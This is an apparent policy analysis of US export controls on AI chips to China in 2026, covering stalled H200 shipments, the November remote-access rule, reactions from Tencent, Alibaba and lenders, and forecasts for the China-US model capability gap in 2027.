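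In November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would be worth about $18 billion. Nvidia's sales to China of licensed Hopper products, which include the H200, were only $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, so customers had probably not paid for most of these chips. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, without giving a reason.

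US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" from China, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Prices suggest that Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's H200 chips but their government held the companies back. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

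The episode therefore did not test the effect of large H200 sales. Even if all ten approved buyers had received 10,000 chips each, China's total compute would have grown by less than 4 percent. Under the delay formula, at the middle rates of progress used earlier, that is a gain of four or five days. A single laboratory could benefit much more, since 10,000 H200s could pre-train a model like DeepSeek's V4 Pro in about a month.

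In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could get limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, but should use Chinese chips first for inference. Beijing left 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which suggests that it doesn't think the total number of chips decides the race. But it would have had little reason to make an exception for training if Chinese chips could already do that job well.

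### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the export controls, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale interprets that statement as a sign of disagreement within the government.

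BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides or will provide more than 12 million units of TPP to companies headquartered in China. The same applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in other countries under American arms embargoes.

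The threshold equals about 750 H100s, less than half of what a company could have ordered without a licence under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. At 35 percent of peak speed, 750 H100s would take about 14 months to pre-train V4 Pro. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips without a licence for many experiments, but not for a flagship training run. Tencent's deal for 15,000 B200s is almost 50 times the threshold.

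The rule also covers chips that a data centre already has. If the owner starts renting them to Chinese customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. National Law Review (2026) explains that using an intermediary doesn't avoid the requirement, and that linked data centres count as one if they share computing resources or workloads. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is also needed when someone else rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. If a data centre will not or cannot say enough about its customers, the supplier must assume it needs a licence.

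Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. BIS says an older rule also required a licence in some cases where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It urges companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Some large sites built for a single Chinese tenant may therefore face questions about past shipments as well as future service.

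A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part if their suppliers file monthly reports, but not from the limit on serving Chinese customers. BIS can add more countries. It also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

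The rule leaves several ways for Chinese companies to keep some capacity. BIS will judge licence applications case by case, so it could approve many of them. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, which matters to ByteDance, but the exemption would not let it train a language model. A company might also rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centres, though this would suit inference much better than training.

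The rule may also face legal challenges. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress, and Congress has not passed the bill. For now, enforcement matters more than the rule's details. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* quotes Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, calling the rule "a pretty big shift" provided there is "at least half-hearted enforcement". Washington is sending more export-control officers to its embassies, but the February deadline could prompt owners in Malaysia to smuggle their chips into China.

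### First reactions

Tencent and Alibaba reported their quarterly results in the same week, and both distinguished between training models and running them for users. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, expected no impact on its cloud business, which mainly runs finished models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. But Lau said training the next Hunyuan model would take longer. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. His admission is fairly credible because investors would have preferred to hear that nothing had changed, though he also had a reason to criticise the rule.

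Lau said in 2023 that Tencent had enough chips for a couple more generations of Hunyuan, and the company made a similar claim in 2025. Those statements were probably right, since Tencent kept training, but a stockpile large enough for one generation of models may be too small for the next. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan on equipment and other capital in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. It may have made some of those purchases early because it expected new restrictions.

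Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the rule would affect the company's products and services in 2027. He suggested cloud revenue growth could slow to between 30 and 45 percent before returning to 50 percent or more by 2028. Wu also said that chips from T-Head, Alibaba's own chip designer, could already train very large models, but that it was too early to say how the rule would affect Alibaba's Qwen models. Both statements can be true if T-Head's chips are good enough but too few, since Wu doesn't expect production to rise sharply until 2027 or 2028.

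Lenders and suppliers reacted within days. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, according to The Straits Times. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, a Malaysian bank, said at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies estimated the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027, but that Nvidia said it had enough other buyers to make up the difference. If Nvidia is right, many of the chips that Chinese companies would have used will go to American companies, which will increase the American advantage in compute further.

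Chinese developers were worried. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the rule and the American measures against distillation together amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. In the same article, The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Jia Zijian, the founder of an education company, said that businesses that only build on existing models had hardly noticed.

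China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect but did not resolve their dispute over AI chips, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

### Why a real effect would be hard to see

Each change in supply was probably too small to show up clearly in the capability gap, even if chips set the pace. Suppose China's stock of compute would have grown from 100 units to 250 in a year, but a new control blocks a third of the additions, so the stock grows only to 200. If the largest training runs shrink in proportion, the delay formula gives about one extra month of lag after one year and less than a month and a half after two. A one-month change is within the scores' margin of error, and the lag moved by more than that in 2025 alone.

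The controls also came too close together to separate their effects. In the 24 months after October 2023, Washington restricted memory, blocked sales of the H20 and then allowed them again, after which Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in the same period, and DeepSeek quickly copied the idea. Any estimate of how much the supply of chips contributed to the narrow gap of January 2025 therefore has to account for the new method.

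Kumar and Sahu argue that the gap in chips widened while the gap in models shrank, so better American hardware isn't producing much better models. Part of their evidence is the 2.7 percent lead reported by Stanford, which is a poor guide to how many months the lead amounts to. Their argument also depends on what would have happened without the controls. If Chinese laboratories were improving their methods faster than American ones anyway, the gap in models might have closed completely with more chips.

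Properly estimating the controls' effect would require a comparison with similar laboratories that did not face them. Jin and colleagues' comparison of Chinese and American developers covered GitHub activity, not model capability. Mistral and other laboratories outside both countries can buy the chips, but they have less money and different aims.

The November rule offers a better comparison because it affects Chinese laboratories unequally. Moonshot and Alibaba relied heavily on rented chips, whereas DeepSeek had kept more of its training at home. Researchers could compare how fast each laboratory's scores rose before and after February 2027. If the heavy renters slowed more than the others, that would be evidence of a causal effect, since all of them face the same American competition and new methods. The sample would still be small, perhaps half a dozen laboratories that each release two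 or three important models a year. Some will also receive large deliveries of Chinese chips in the same months, which would make the rule's effect harder to isolate.

### What each view predicts for 2027

Several forecasts from November 2026 are specific enough to check.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | Restricting remote access is worth six months of AI lead |
| A forecast that Ahmed reports | Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind |
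| Benjamin Ho, Maybank | New models come out much more slowly, and start-ups suffer most |
| Martin Lau, Tencent | The next Hunyuan model takes longer, but China's chip industry develops faster |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | T-Head's production rises in 2027 or 2028, which gives Alibaba more control over the pace of its models |

ChinaTalk's figure of six months is much higher than the delay formula gives for China as a whole. If China lost a third of its compute suitable for training advanced models, roughly the rented share, the lag would grow by one to two months. A six-month delay would require training runs to shrink to about a quarter or a fifth of their planned size. That could happen at a start-up that rents nearly all its training chips, but not at a company with large data centres in China.

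If the denial view is right, the effect should appear in the second half of 2027. Models released before then could come largely from training runs finished on rented chips before the February deadline. After that, Moonshot and MiniMax should fall behind richer Chinese companies, because they would have to rent chips from their competitors. Ho says SMIC is already running at 98 percent of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest Chinese chips, so domestic production could not quickly replace the chips that laboratories lose. The best Chinese models should be more than seven months behind by the end of 2027, and further behind if American companies succeed in blocking distillation.

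If the abundance view is right, Chinese laboratories should keep up their release schedule and stay about four to seven months behind. DeepSeek's V5 would be an early test of whether Huawei's chips can replace rented ones. AFP reports that Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on its own chips. Strong models from both companies would show that Chinese chips can support frontier training, if the companies disclose how much of the training ran on them. Grey-market prices for Nvidia chips should also fall as domestic supply grows.

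The gap could also hold steady because the rule fails to reduce supply. Three data centres in Johor hold most of the overseas compute that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants, so the number of Chinese customers still using them after 17 February will be an early sign of whether the rule is working.
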